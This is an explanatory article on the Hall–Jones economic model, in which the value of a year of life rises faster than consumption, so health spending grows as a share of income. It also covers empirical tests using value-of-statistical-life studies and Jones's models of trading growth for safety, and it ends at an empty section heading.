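# The Hall–Jones Model of Health Spending and Safety as a Luxury Good

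## Why would people spend a larger share of income on staying alive as they grow richer?

The Hall–Jones model describes how a society should divide its income between health care and everything else. The economists Robert Hall and Charles Jones published it in 2007 in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*. They argued that people who choose well will spend a rising share of their income on health as they grow richer, because extra consumption within a year loses its value quickly, while extra years of life do not. Jones (2024) later used the argument in *The AI Dilemma* to ask how much risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth.

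Hall and Jones looked to people's preferences to explain why the United States was spending a growing share of its resources on health. By their measure, which counts household and government consumption but not investment, that share rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 9.4% in 1975 and 15.4% in 2000. Life expectancy at birth rose over the same half-century from 68.2 to 76.9 years. Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, noted that the health share had risen since 1960 in every country with data in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. These countries pay for care in very different ways, which suggests that the rise is not just a result of American health insurance encouraging overuse of costly treatment, as it may do. Hall and Jones accepted that new medical technology plays a part, but nobody has to use an expensive treatment merely because it exists, and the decision to invent it also needs explaining.

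### Marginal utility, luxuries and the price of risk

Economists describe well-being with a utility function, u(c), which assigns a number to each level of consumption c. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra well-being from one more unit of consumption. It falls as consumption rises, so a third car adds less to a household's well-being than the first did.

A good's income elasticity is the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by 1%. If spending on restaurants rises by 1.5%, for example, restaurant meals have an income elasticity of 1.5. A good with an income elasticity above 1 takes a growing share of the budget as people get richer, and economists call it a luxury good (Hall and Jones use the older term "superior good"). A luxury in this sense need not be frivolous, and Hall and Jones argue that survival is one.

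Survival has no market price, so economists look at what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a guidance page from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their own chance of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer of them would die that year, and together they would pay $10 million. That total is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is different from what any one of them would pay to escape certain death.

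### The model in three equations

Hall and Jones start with a deliberately bare version. A person faces the same risk of death at every age, has the same income every year and cares about distant years as much as near ones. If the yearly chance of dying is 1/x, life expectancy is x years, and expected lifetime utility is the number of years multiplied by the utility of each:

U = x · u(c)

Each year, a person's income y goes to consumption c and health spending h, so c + h = y. Health spending raises life expectancy x through a production function, x = f(h). A social planner, an imagined decision-maker who wants the best outcome for everyone, chooses the split that maximizes lifetime utility, f(h) · u(c). This split shows how much people ought to spend on health, and it predicts actual spending only to the extent that real institutions come close to it.

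Consider moving one dollar a year from consumption to health. The person gains f′(h) extra years, each worth u(c), and loses u′(c) of well-being in each of the f(h) years of life. At the best split the gain and the loss are equal:

f′(h) · u(c) = f(h) · u′(c)

Divide both sides by f(h) · u′(c), then multiply by h/c, and the condition becomes:

h/c = [f′(h)h / f(h)] · [u(c) / (u′(c)c)]

If s is the share of income that goes to health, the left side is s/(1 − s). The first bracket is η, the elasticity of life expectancy with respect to health spending, which is the percentage gain in life expectancy from spending 1% more on health. The second bracket is one divided by the elasticity of utility with respect to consumption. Hall and Jones therefore write the optimal share in terms of the ratio of the health elasticity to the consumption elasticity.

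The second bracket also has a meaning in money. A year alive yields u(c) of well-being. Dividing by u′(c) converts well-being into dollars, and dividing again by c expresses the dollars as a multiple of what the person consumes in a year. This is the value of a year of life, v(c), and the whole model comes down to:

s/(1 − s) = η · v(c)

If a life-year were worth four years of consumption at every income level, and η were constant, the share of income spent on health would not change as people grew richer. For the share to rise with η constant, the dollar value of a life-year has to grow faster than consumption.

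This derivation holds income fixed, so using it to ask what happens as income grows is a shortcut, as Hall and Jones acknowledge. In their full model, incomes grow and risks vary with age, and they report that the shortcut predicts that model's results quite well.

### Why the level of utility matters

The formula contains the level of utility, u(c), as well as its slope. In most other economic problems, the level doesn't affect people's choices. For example, adding 100 to the utility of every possible outcome wouldn't change how much someone chooses to save.

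Adding a constant to utility usually leaves choices unchanged, but Rosen (1988), in *The Value of Changes in Life Expectancy*, explained why it matters when survival is at stake. Suppose a person survives with probability p and has utility a(c), and otherwise dies and has utility M. Expected utility is p · a(c) + (1 − p) · M. Subtracting M from both outcomes leaves the ranking of all gambles unchanged and reduces the expression to p · u(c), where u(c) = a(c) − M. Death now has utility zero, and u(c) measures the gap between being alive and being dead, so adding a positive constant to u(c) widens that gap. In the Hall–Jones model, adding k to u(c) adds k · x to lifetime utility, or k for each year lived, and the planner will give up more consumption to extend life.

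The gap is also hard to observe. Rosen pointed out that it cannot be inferred from how much people save or work, since those choices depend only on marginal utility. Similarly, the economist Philip Trammell notes in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that attitudes to financial risk show how curved the utility function is, but not how far it lies above the utility of death. Measuring the gap requires looking at choices that involve danger, such as how much extra pay people demand for hazardous jobs.

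Hall and Jones took the utility function that economists use for saving and investment and added a constant:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

Here γ is the curvature: a 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by γ%. The constant ū (b in the 2007 paper) sets the height of the curve above death. Working out u(c)/(u′(c)c) gives the value of a life-year:

v(c) = ūc^(γ−1) + 1/(1 − γ), or v(c) = ū + log c when γ = 1

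When γ is above 1, the term c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ) is negative at every level of consumption. Without the constant ū, every life would then be worse than death, and the planner would want lives to be as short as possible. Many earlier papers omitted the constant, which confined their numerical work to γ between 0 and 1, where utility is positive without it. In those papers v(c) is fixed at 1/(1 − γ). For example, in Arthur's *The Economics of Risks to Life* (1979), a year of life is worth c/ε, where ε is the constant elasticity of utility. If ε is one half, the year is worth two years' consumption to rich and poor alike. In such a model, preferences cannot make the health share rise as income grows.

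With the constant in place, γ can exceed 1 and v(c) rises with consumption. The dollar value of a life-year then grows more than γ times as fast as consumption, and the ratio of the two growth rates falls towards γ as people become rich. Utility is also bounded above, meaning that u(c) never exceeds ū however large consumption becomes. An upper bound is sufficient for v(c) to rise but not necessary, since log utility has no upper bound and v(c) still rises, though slowly.

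### What a year of life is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), the working-paper version of the 2024 article, starts from a value of a statistical life (VSL) of about $10 million for a 40-year-old American with perhaps 40 years left. That makes a year of life worth about $250,000. Consumption per person was around $40,000 a year, so v, the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption, is about 6.

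The figure of 6 is a rough estimate. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) divided the same $10 million by consumption of $56,000 per person, which gives about 180 years of consumption. Spread over 40 years, that makes each year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. Rosen had used the wages of men in risky jobs to value life at age 42 at $630,000 in 1986 dollars. At an interest rate of 8%, his figures make a year of life worth about 2.8 years of consumption, and rates between 0 and 12% give values from about 1 to 4. Rosen warned that other wage studies gave values of life up to five times larger.

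With v = 6 and today's consumption set at c = 1, the choice of γ fixes the constant, which is 7 when γ = 2. Utility today is then 7 − 1 = 6. Doubling consumption would raise it to 6.5, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Since lifetime utility is years multiplied by utility per year, living one sixth longer at today's standard would be as good as unlimited consumption for a life of normal length.

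The utility function also ranks life below death when consumption is low enough. With γ = 2 and ū = 7, utility is negative whenever consumption is below one seventh of today's level, or about $5,700 a year. The threshold is about $11,000 with γ = 3 and about $100 with log utility. Many people live on less than $5,700 and plainly want to go on living. Hall and Jones require only that utility be positive over the range of consumption they study, so this problem does not undermine their argument about rich countries, but it is a good reason not to use the same function to judge how well the poor live.

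### A worked example

These figures are illustrative, not estimates. Suppose η is 0.03, so that 1% more health spending lengthens life by 0.03%. With v = 6, the formula gives s/(1 − s) = 0.18, which means a health share of about 15%, close to the American figure for 2000. Now suppose consumption doubles while η stays the same.

| Utility function | v at c = 1 | v at c = 2 | Health share at c = 1 | Health share at c = 2 |
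|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 3, ū = 6.5 | 6 | 25.5 | 15% | 43% |
| γ = 2, ū = 7 | 6 | 13 | 15% | 28% |
| Log utility, ū = 6 | 6 | 6.7 | 15% | 17% |
| γ = 1/2, no constant | 2 | 2 | 6% | 6% |

With γ = 2, health spending grows more than fourfold while total income grows by a factor of about 2.4, an income elasticity of roughly 1.7. With log utility, the elasticity is about 1.1, so health is still a luxury, but barely. The last row starts from a lower share because v must equal 2 when γ = 1/2 and there is no constant. A larger η would raise the starting share to 15%, and the share would stay at that level as income grew.

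Everyone in the table puts a higher dollar value on life after growing richer. Even for the person in the last row, the value of a life-year doubles when consumption doubles. The health share depends on whether that value grows faster than consumption, and the choice between γ = 1 and γ = 2 greatly affects this.

### The race with diminishing returns

The example kept η constant, but there is little reason to expect that in practice. The cheapest ways of saving lives may come first, so later spending may save fewer lives per dollar. Hall and Jones describe the outcome as a race between the falling marginal utility of consumption and diminishing returns in producing health. The share of income spent on health rises only if v(c) grows by a larger percentage than η shrinks.

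If γ = 2, η could fall from 0.03 to just under 0.014 in the doubling above before the health share stopped rising. With log utility, a drop of about a tenth would cancel the whole effect. Jones's 2013 summary extends the basic intuition to log utility. The value of life does rise faster than consumption in that case, but the health share need not rise. No amount of curvature can overcome a hard biological limit either. Hall and Jones note that if nobody could live past 100 whatever doctors did, health spending would stop rising once people reached that age. They estimate that η declines only gradually, and the case for a rising share depends on that estimate as well as on γ.

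The first equation may also overvalue long lives. It multiplies years by utility per year, so a life of 160 years is exactly twice as good as one of 80 at the same standard of living, and many people would say that the later years add less. Hall and Jones reply by replacing x with a power of x, so that lifetime utility is x^α · u(c). If α is one half, doubling the length of life raises lifetime utility by only 41%. The optimal split becomes s/(1 − s) = α · η · v(c). A smaller α lowers the health share at every income, but α is constant, so the rise in v(c) still raises the share. This reply works for power functions of x, but if people became sated with years in the way that γ above 1 makes them sated with goods, the elasticity of utility to life expectancy would fall as lives grew longer. For the health share to keep rising, v(c) would then have to rise fast enough to offset that decline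 as well.

Trammell objects that the model moves people along one fixed utility curve, u(c), as they grow richer, when in reality the things they can buy keep changing. Trammell argues that a typical person would be better off with enough of the goods sold in London in 2025 than with unlimited quantities of those sold there in 1500. New products can therefore raise the curve and also make it steeper, which keeps marginal utility from falling as fast as the fixed curve implies. If future products raised marginal utility by a larger proportion than utility, the dollar value of a year of life would fall, and people could become richer while caring less about safety. Trammell accepts that growth has tended to increase concern for health and safety, but does not think it must.

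## Does the model explain the rise in health spending?

Whether a richer country should spend a larger share of its income on health depends on how fast v(c) grows and how fast η shrinks. Theory doesn't determine either rate. Hall and Jones estimated the returns to health spending from fifty years of American death rates and took the curvature γ from research on saving, asset prices and labor supply.

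### The estimated model

The full model has 20 five-year age groups, from newborns to people in their late nineties. It starts in 1950 and moves in five-year steps. In each period, a planner who gives everyone alive equal weight allocates the available resources. Income per person follows its actual path until 2000 and then grows by 2.31% a year, its historical average. In the best allocation, people of all ages consume the same amount, but health spending varies with age. At each age, the planner spends on health up to the point where the cost of saving one more life equals the value of that life, including any improvement in its quality.

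To find that cost, Hall and Jones needed to know how much health spending lowers death rates. Spending rose and death rates fell throughout the period, but Americans also became better educated, smoked less and breathed cleaner air, so the trends alone cannot show how much of the fall was due to medicine. Hall and Jones assumed that medical technology and medical spending together accounted for two-thirds of the fall in deaths from causes other than accidents and homicide. Under this assumption, better technology explains 35% of the fall and extra resources explain 32%, averaged across ages.

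Under this assumption, spending 1% more on the very young or the middle-aged, whose death rates fell most, improves their health by 0.25% to 0.40%. Health here means the inverse of the death rate. For the oldest group, the improvement is only 0.04%. These elasticities differ from η, which is the elasticity of life expectancy. Most people in a rich country die old, so cutting death rates by 1% at every age lengthens the average life by much less than 1%.

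In 2000, saving one more life among people in their early forties cost about $1.9 million, or $52,000 per year of life gained. A year of life cost $8,000 among children under five and $379,000 among people in their early nineties. Published estimates of the value of a statistical life (VSL) at the time ranged from about $2 million to $9 million. By the lowest estimate, the United States was spending about the right amount on people in their early forties, but by any higher one it was spending too little.

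### Thirty percent by 2050

The baseline sets γ at 2. People with a high γ prefer steady consumption, so they postpone little of it when interest rates rise and demand a large premium for holding risky shares. They also tend to work less when wages rise, because extra income quickly becomes less valuable to them. Hall and Jones cite research on all three kinds of behavior and call 2 a reasonable value. But Raj Chetty's 2006 labor-supply study, which they cite, found an average γ of about 1 and treated 2 as an upper limit.

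In most of Hall and Jones's model runs, the optimal health share passes 30% by 2050, and the full range is 23% to 45%. The lowest figure comes from near-log utility (γ = 1.01). In that run the optimal share falls over time because the returns to health spending diminish faster than the marginal utility of consumption declines. In a draft circulated in 2004, Hall and Jones projected a share of 33% by mid-century.

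The level of the optimal share depends on the VSL, which the baseline sets at $3 million, near the bottom of the published range. At $5 million, the optimal share in 2000 is 28%, almost double what Americans actually spent. The baseline is close to actual spending in 2000 in large part because of the VSL chosen, so the fit is weak evidence for the model. The model's prediction of how the share changes over time is a better test.

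The planner's choice predicts actual spending only if real institutions come close to it. Hall and Jones deliberately left out Medicare, employers' insurance plans and hospitals because they were asking how much the nation should spend, and they don't explain how such institutions would come to follow people's preferences. If actual spending falls short of the optimum, a defender of the model can always reply that the country is spending too little.

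### Health spending since 2000

American health spending was 18.0% of GDP in 2024, according to the *NHE Fact Sheet* from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. TechTarget reported that the agency's actuaries estimate 18.4% for 2025. Neither figure is comparable with the paper's 15.4% for 2000, which excludes investment from both health spending and total spending. The OECD's American figure for 2024, which also excludes investment in medical facilities, is 17.2% of GDP, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Spending Reached 17.2% of GDP as Coverage Models Differ* (2026). Household consumption and government purchases make up about 85% of American GDP, so dividing 17.2% by 0.85 gives a health share of about 20% on the paper's measure.

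A steady climb in the health share from 15.4% in 2000 to 30% in 2050 would have passed 21% in 2024, so spending is slightly behind the projection. Income is much further behind. Growth of 2.31% a year would have made Americans 73% richer by 2024, but real GDP per person rose by about 37%. With that smaller increase, the previous section's worked example gives a health share between 19% and 20% if γ = 2, and 16% under log utility.

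The γ = 2 case appears to succeed, but it gets the timing wrong. The official share reached about 17% of GDP by 2010 and barely moved until the pandemic, although incomes grew faster in the 2010s than in the 2000s. Rising income cannot explain that pattern. One flat decade does not refute a theory of the long-run trend, since the share also flattened in the late 1990s and then resumed its rise, but it does show that something other than income drives spending for a decade at a time.

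Projections that extended the old trend were less accurate. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected that health spending would reach 25% of GDP in 2025 if laws did not change. Spending growth has since picked up, exceeding 7% in each of the three years to 2025. An official projection made before the latest figures puts the share at 20.3% of GDP in 2033, or about 23% on the paper's measure.

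Life expectancy was about 79 years in 2024, roughly two years higher than in 2000. That is close to the steady pace needed to reach the model's projection of 81.5 years in 2050, and well below the earlier pace of 1.7 years per decade. The agreement may be a coincidence, since drug overdoses and Covid-19, which the model does not include, held life expectancy back.

### Does the value of life rise faster than income?

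Studies of the VSL allow a more direct test. The dollar value of a year of life is u(c)/u′(c). When consumption rises by 1%, utility rises by u′(c)c/u(c) percent, which is 1/v, and marginal utility falls by γ%. The value of a life-year therefore rises by the sum of the two:

elasticity of the value of a life-year = γ + 1/v

With v = 6, γ is about 1.83 if the elasticity is 2 and about 0.83 if it is 1. When the elasticity is 1, the constant ū is zero and v stays at 6 however rich people become, as in Arthur's model, so the health share can rise only if η rises. If the elasticity is below 1, v falls as people get richer, which pushes the health share down.

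The empirical studies measure how the VSL changes with income, which is close to, but not exactly, what the formula needs. The VSL also rises as people live longer, because more years are at stake, and consumption grows more slowly than income when the health share is rising.

Hall and Jones pointed to two studies suggesting that the value of life grows about twice as fast as income. Costa and Kahn, in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, estimated the American VSL at ten-year intervals and found an elasticity of 1.5 to 1.7 with respect to national income per person. The other study, a 2000 working paper on Taiwan, has a later history that is awkward for the model.

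*Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) is the revised version. Between 1982 and 1997 the Taiwanese VSL rose fivefold, while household earnings rose by 60% and GDP per person rose about two and a half times. If income caused the whole change, the elasticity is between 2 and 5. But the workers who mind danger least tend to take the most dangerous jobs, so a change in the average VSL may reflect a change in who does which job. To allow for this, Hammitt and his coauthors predicted the risk each worker would accept, calculated a VSL from that year's relationship between wages and risk, and compared these values with household income. The elasticity fell to between 0.65 and 0.91. They add that Costa and Kahn's estimate may have the same problem.

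The correction may go too far. The wage equation assumes that in any one year a given risk raises every worker's pay by the same percentage, so the predicted VSL is proportional to the predicted wage regardless of workers' actual preferences. Household incomes also varied much more between workers in the same year than average income did over the sixteen years. The corrected figure therefore probably reflects differences between workers more than Taiwan's growth.

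Surveys in China also give a high estimate of the income elasticity over time. Hammitt, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk in China*, compared answers from 2005 and 2016 and found that the VSL had risen from about $22,000 to $550,000. This implies an elasticity of about 2.5 if income was the only cause, but income alone is unlikely to explain a 25-fold rise in eleven years.

Estimates from studies that compare people or countries are lower. Viscusi and Aldy (2003), in *The value of a statistical life*, reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries and estimated that the income elasticity of the value of a statistical life is 0.5 to 0.6. Viscusi and Masterman (2017), in *Income elasticities and global values of a statistical life*, found similar values within the United States and values just above 1 elsewhere. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors*, the largest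 recent analysis, covers 276 studies from 49 countries and finds an elasticity of 1.0 to 1.1.

| Study | What it compares | Income elasticity of VSL | Implied γ if v = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and Kahn | US, 1940–1980 | 1.5–1.7 | 1.3–1.5 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, uncorrected | Taiwan, 1982–1997 | 2–5 | 1.8–4.8 |
| Hammitt and colleagues, corrected | Taiwanese workers, all years pooled | 0.65–0.91 | 0.5–0.7 |
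| Hammitt and colleagues | China, 2005 and 2016 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Viscusi and Aldy | Studies from ten countries | 0.5–0.6 | 0.3–0.4 |
| Viscusi and Masterman | Studies within the US | 0.5–0.7 | 0.3–0.5 |
| OECD | Studies from 49 countries | 1.0–1.1 | 0.8–0.9 |

In comparisons over time, the estimated effect of income includes the effects of everything else that changed along with it. People may learn more about dangers or come to care more about safety for reasons other than income. Hammitt and colleagues suggest that old, hazardous industries may also have had to raise wages to keep workers from leaving for newer industries with better careers. Some of that extra pay would look like compensation for danger.

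Comparisons between people have the opposite weakness. They tend to make the VSL look less sensitive to income than it is, because income in a single year is a poor guide to lifetime resources. Neighbors with different incomes also share roads, hospitals and ideas about acceptable risk, all of which may change when a whole society gets richer. The Hall–Jones model is about a whole society getting richer, so good evidence over time would be more relevant, but there is very little of it. When the OECD used only changes within countries, its estimate of the income elasticity was 1.6, with a confidence interval from −1.5 to 4.8, which is compatible with almost any view. A smaller Czech study that the OECD cites repeated a survey after five years and found 0.77.

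The VSL could grow faster than income even if γ is not high, partly because life may have improved in ways that consumption statistics miss. In *When GDP Misleads*, Trammell and Jones (2026) use the growth of the American VSL to infer how much better life has become. Their calculation suggests that lifetime utility may have risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas a fixed utility function implies that it about doubled. This result is sensitive to the interest rate. Raising the rate by four percentage points turns the gain into a loss of more than half.

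The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises an elasticity of 1, with 0.5 as a check when adjusting values between rich countries. If 1 is right, preferences alone give no reason for the health share to rise. But an elasticity of 1 is hard to reconcile with standard theory, which implies that the elasticity should exceed people's aversion to financial risk (γ in this model). Hammitt and colleagues note that estimates of that aversion start at around 1 and often exceed 5. Either people's choices are more complicated than the model allows, for example because they can change their working hours, or one set of estimates is badly off.

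### Technology, insurance and costs

Joseph Newhouse argued in 1992 that new medical technology was the main cause of rising spending. Ageing, insurance, income and prices together seemed to explain less than half of the growth, and technology was the obvious candidate for the rest. CBO took a similar view in 2008. Hall and Jones reply that the rising value of life explains why people invent and use the technology. Their reply assumes income has a large effect on the demand for health, but Newhouse's evidence from American households suggests the effect is small, with individuals' health spending rising much less than in proportion to their income.

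Hall and Jones argue that insurance hides the effect of income on health spending by limiting what individuals can choose. They also observe that, among people with sedentary jobs, the better paid seem to exercise more, even though their time is worth more. Comparisons between countries fit the model better, since they show health spending rising more than in proportion to income.

The slowdown after 2010 fits the technology account better. Medical Xpress' *Slowdown in health care spending growth could save Americans $770 billion* (2013) describes work by David Cutler and Nikhil Sahni, who attributed it partly to slower development of new drugs and technologies and to greater efficiency. If the pace of invention doesn't depend on income, spending can stall while incomes keep growing.

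Burton Weisbrod (1991) attributed the rise in health spending to insurance. When insurers pay for whatever works, companies have reason to develop effective treatments regardless of cost, and expensive treatments make people want more insurance. The rise in health spending as a share of GDP across the OECD rebuts the claim that American insurance alone is responsible. It is weaker evidence against Weisbrod's broader argument, because nearly all rich countries shield patients from most of the cost of care and buy many of the same drugs and machines.

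Preferences also cannot explain why America spends so much more than its peers. Canada and the United Kingdom each spend about 11% of GDP on health, and the OECD average is 9.3%. Yet Canadians and Britons live longer than Americans on average.

The economist William Baumol offered an explanation that does not require health to be a luxury. It is hard to make nurses much more productive, but hospitals must still raise their pay to keep up with wages elsewhere. Care therefore becomes more expensive relative to manufactured goods, and if people keep buying it, its share of spending rises. The Hall–Jones model is poorly suited to testing this explanation because its elasticities do not depend on the price of care, so a higher price leaves the optimal share roughly unchanged. Recent figures suggest that price is not currently the main cause of rising spending. The Fiscal Times' *Healthcare Spending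 Jumped to $5.3 Trillion, or 18% of Economy, in 2024* (2026) reports that greater use and complexity of care accounted for half of that year's increase and prices for about a third. These figures cover only one year's growth, however, so they are weak evidence about the previous seventy years.

Daron Acemoglu, Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo pose the most direct challenge. In *Income and Health Spending* (2013), they measured how hospital spending responded when changes in oil prices raised incomes more in oil-rich parts of the American South than elsewhere. They estimated an income elasticity of about 0.7, with a confidence interval reaching up to 1.1. At an elasticity of 0.7, health spending's share of income would fall as income grows. Jones answers that the income changes were local and temporary. A family that expects a boom to end will save much of the extra money, and a boom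 in one region will not lead companies to invent new treatments for the whole country. This objection weakens the study as a test of national growth over fifty years, but it is not evidence that the long-run elasticity is above 1.

### How much health does more spending buy?

The model's explanation also depends on extra care improving health, but a good deal of research suggests that extra care often achieves little. Health economists call this "flat of the curve" medicine. Hall and Jones cite several such studies, including ones on more intensive treatment of heart attacks in the elderly and on the introduction of Medicare. They also cite contrary evidence that particular treatments have saved many lives. By one estimate, specific treatments accounted for 40% of the fall in heart-disease deaths between 1968 and 1976.

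Both findings can be true, because treatments invented since 1950 may have been worth their total cost even if the last dollar spent on them bought almost nothing. The Incidental Economist's *The value of health care* compares this with housing, where shelter is worth paying for but a particular house may not need another bedroom.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that medicine accounts for two-thirds of the mortality decline. The estimated cost of saving a life is inversely proportional to that fraction. Lowering it to one-half, the only alternative the paper tests, raises the cost for someone in their early forties from $1.9 million to $2.5 million, still below the baseline VSL of $3 million. At one-quarter, the cost would be about $5 million, and by the paper's baseline Americans in 2000 would already have been spending too much on people of that age.

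## When should a society give up growth for safety?

The 2007 model takes growth as given and is used to work out how much of the extra income should go to survival. But growth itself can be dangerous. People first thought lead paint and asbestos were safe, and the science behind new medicines also made engineered viruses possible. In *Life and Growth*, Jones asks whether a society should keep inventing if most new ideas raise living standards but a few kill people. The paper changed a good deal between the 2011 working paper and the 2016 version in the *Journal of Political Economy*. The simplest model, in which a society chooses how fast to grow, comes from the 2011 version.

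### Choosing a speed

People in this model live for two periods. They consume c₀ when young and choose a growth rate g, so those who survive consume c = c₀(1 + g) when old. Faster growth makes survival less likely:

U = u(c₀) + e^(−δg) · u(c₀(1 + g))

Here δ is the extra mortality per unit of growth. If δ is 0.1, doubling consumption (g = 1) adds about a 10% chance of death.

Raising g slightly adds u′(c)c₀ to well-being in old age, and costs δ · u(c) because fewer people get there. At the best growth rate the two are equal, which gives:

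1 + g = [u′(c)c / u(c)] / δ

The bracketed term equals 1/v(c), so the society should grow more slowly when a year of life is worth more relative to consumption.

With γ = 1/2 and no constant, v(c) is 2 at every income. If δ is 0.1, then 1 + g = 5, so consumption grows fivefold every generation, forever. A third of each generation dies before old age, and people in the model accept this because they value consumption so highly.

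With γ = 2 and ū = 7, v(c) is 7c − 1, which rises with consumption, so growth slows as people get richer. Starting from today's consumption (c = 1), the first three generations choose growth of 27%, 12% and 5%. Growth stops when v(c) reaches 1/δ, or 10, which happens at c = 11/7, only 57% above today's level. With log utility and ū = 6, growth also stops, but at about 55 times today's consumption, which would take some 200 years to reach at 2% a year.

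The conclusion that growth should stop completely depends on risk being proportional to growth. Jones also considers a mortality rate that rises more than proportionally with growth, so that a little growth is almost harmless. The best growth rate then still falls towards zero, but consumption rises without limit.

### Separate deaths or one catastrophe

In a 2010 draft, Jones set out two possible meanings of the death rate in this model. The risk may fall on each person separately, as with asbestos, so a predictable fraction of each generation dies early and society carries on. Or everyone may share a single risk, such as nuclear war, which either the whole society survives or nobody does.

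If the risk is shared, a society that chooses the fivefold growth of the γ = 1/2 case has a 67% chance of surviving each generation and less than a 2% chance of surviving ten in a row. Any society that accepts the same risk in every generation will eventually go extinct. With γ = 2, the risks shrink along with growth, and in the example above they add up to about a 5% chance of catastrophe over all time.

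People choose the same growth rate under both meanings, because each generation considers only its own lifetime. Counting later generations need not make society more cautious, even when the risk is extinction. It would add to the loss from extinction, but also to the gain from growth, because those generations would inherit the higher consumption if all went well.

In the 2013 revision Jones replaced the two-period model with a starker one, called Russian roulette, which the published article keeps. Each generation either does research or stops. Research raises consumption by a fixed proportion ḡ, but with probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. Research is worthwhile, to a close approximation when ḡ is small, as long as:

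ḡ > [π / (1 − π)] · v(c)

Suppose research raises consumption by 50% and carries a 1% risk of disaster. Every generation takes the gamble if γ = 1/2, but if γ = 2 and ū = 7, people should stop once consumption reaches about 4.9 times today's level.

### Inventions that save lives

Neither of these models includes inventions that make life safer, although technology has arguably prevented more deaths than it has caused. Jones therefore built a model with two sectors, one that makes consumption goods and one that makes life-saving goods. Life-saving goods range from drugs and surgery to seat belts, pollution scrubbers and lifeguards. Scientists invent things for one sector or the other, and workers produce the goods. Invention works the same way in both sectors, so any difference in their growth comes from what people want and how well life-saving goods work.

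If h is the amount of life-saving goods per person, the death rate is h^(−β). A 1% increase in h therefore lowers the death rate by β%. At the best allocation:

workers in life-saving / workers in consumption = β · death rate · value of a life

The value of a life here covers all of a person's remaining years and is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. The last two terms move in opposite directions because better life-saving goods leave fewer deaths to prevent, while rising incomes make preventing each death worth more. When γ is above 1, the value of a life relative to consumption eventually rises by γ − 1 percent for every 1% rise in consumption. Resources move towards safety if γ − 1 is greater than β.

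In the basic version of the 2007 model, a constant β is enough for the health share to rise with v(c). It is not enough in the newer model because people discount the future. Once the death rate is very low, halving it again mostly adds years in the distant future, and people give those years little weight.

If γ − 1 is greater than β, the shares of scientists and workers who serve consumption shrink steadily towards zero. Consumption keeps growing all the same, because those who remain become ever more productive. Its long-run growth rate, as a fraction of the rate that fixed shares would allow, is:

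[1 + β(1 + T)] / [1 + (γ − 1)(1 + T)]

T is a technology factor. New ideas come from people in this model, so long-run growth depends on population growth, and T is the growth in output per person that each 1% of population growth can sustain. Jones treats values from 0.5 to 2 as plausible. With γ = 2, β = 0.25 and T = 1, the fraction is 1.5/3, so consumption grows half as fast as it could. The 2011 and 2013 versions give the same results for twelve combinations:

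| T | β = 0.25, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.25, γ = 2 | β = 0.10, γ = 1.5 | β = 0.10, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

The average is 0.56. These figures cover only consumption growth. Jones points out in the 2013 version that GDP grows as fast as it can in the long run, because life-saving goods come to make up nearly all of it.

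If β is greater than γ − 1, scientists and workers gradually move toward the consumption sector, and consumption grows at its full rate. This happens with log utility, even though log utility ended growth in the two-period model.

To find out which case is realistic, Jones compares American death rates, which fell 1.2% a year between 1960 and 2007, with real health spending, which rose 4.1% a year. If spending caused the whole decline, β is about 0.29, which is probably too high. At that value, consumption growth should slow if γ is above roughly 1.3. Among the studies of the value of a statistical life in the previous section, only those that compare different periods suggest a γ that high.

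A simulation in the 2013 version shows what the path might look like. Consumption grows by 1.6% a year today and 1.3% in the long run, although 3.2% is feasible. But to match present-day America, Jones sets β at 0.60, twice the value estimated by attributing the entire fall in mortality to health spending, so the simulation is better taken as an illustration, which is how Jones presents it.

### The direction of research

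If safety is taking priority over growth, research should be shifting towards saving lives. Jones estimates that health accounted for about 7% of American research and development in 1960 and 25% in 2007. In a group of eight OECD countries, the share rose from about 9% in 1991 to 16% in 2006. Drugs and medical equipment also grew from about 4% of American patents in 1963 to more than 13% in 1999, according to the 2013 version of Jones's paper. That version has no research figures later than 2007.

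The trend is clear, but the exact figures are uncertain. The US National Institutes of Health stopped adding up the country's health research in the early 1990s. Jones pieced together the later years from several surveys, on which he says he is far from an expert. Health research is also an imperfect measure of life-saving research. It leaves out work on safer roads and includes work on cosmetic surgery and knee replacements. And if insurance or something else pushed up health spending, drug companies would have done more health research whatever the value of γ.

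Jones also finds that health consumption per person grew by 4.67% a year between 1950 and 2009, while other consumption grew by 1.84%. The ratio of the second rate to the first is about 0.4, which is within the range in the table. But the calculation adjusts both series with the same price index, so the difference in growth rates mostly reflects the rise in the health share. With official price indexes for each sector, the rates are much closer, at 3.10% and 2.05%. The economy is also far from the long run that the table describes, since most research still serves consumption.

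### Why one model ends growth and the other only slows it

In the two-period and roulette models, growth itself is dangerous, so a society that values life highly enough stops growing to eliminate the risk. In the two-sector model, new consumer goods don't cause deaths. The death rate depends on how many life-saving goods people have, so growth in consumption does harm only by using scientists who could be working on safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) likewise concludes that growth in the richer model is less valuable than safety, but not bad.

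Which assumption is better depends on the technology. Jones expects that adding life-saving inventions to the roulette model would not rescue growth, as long as each new idea still carried some risk of disaster. But neither model covers the common case of a technology that stays risky after its invention and that people can pay to make safer. Nuclear weapons, for example, remain dangerous for as long as they exist, but better locks make an accidental launch less likely.

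### The time of perils

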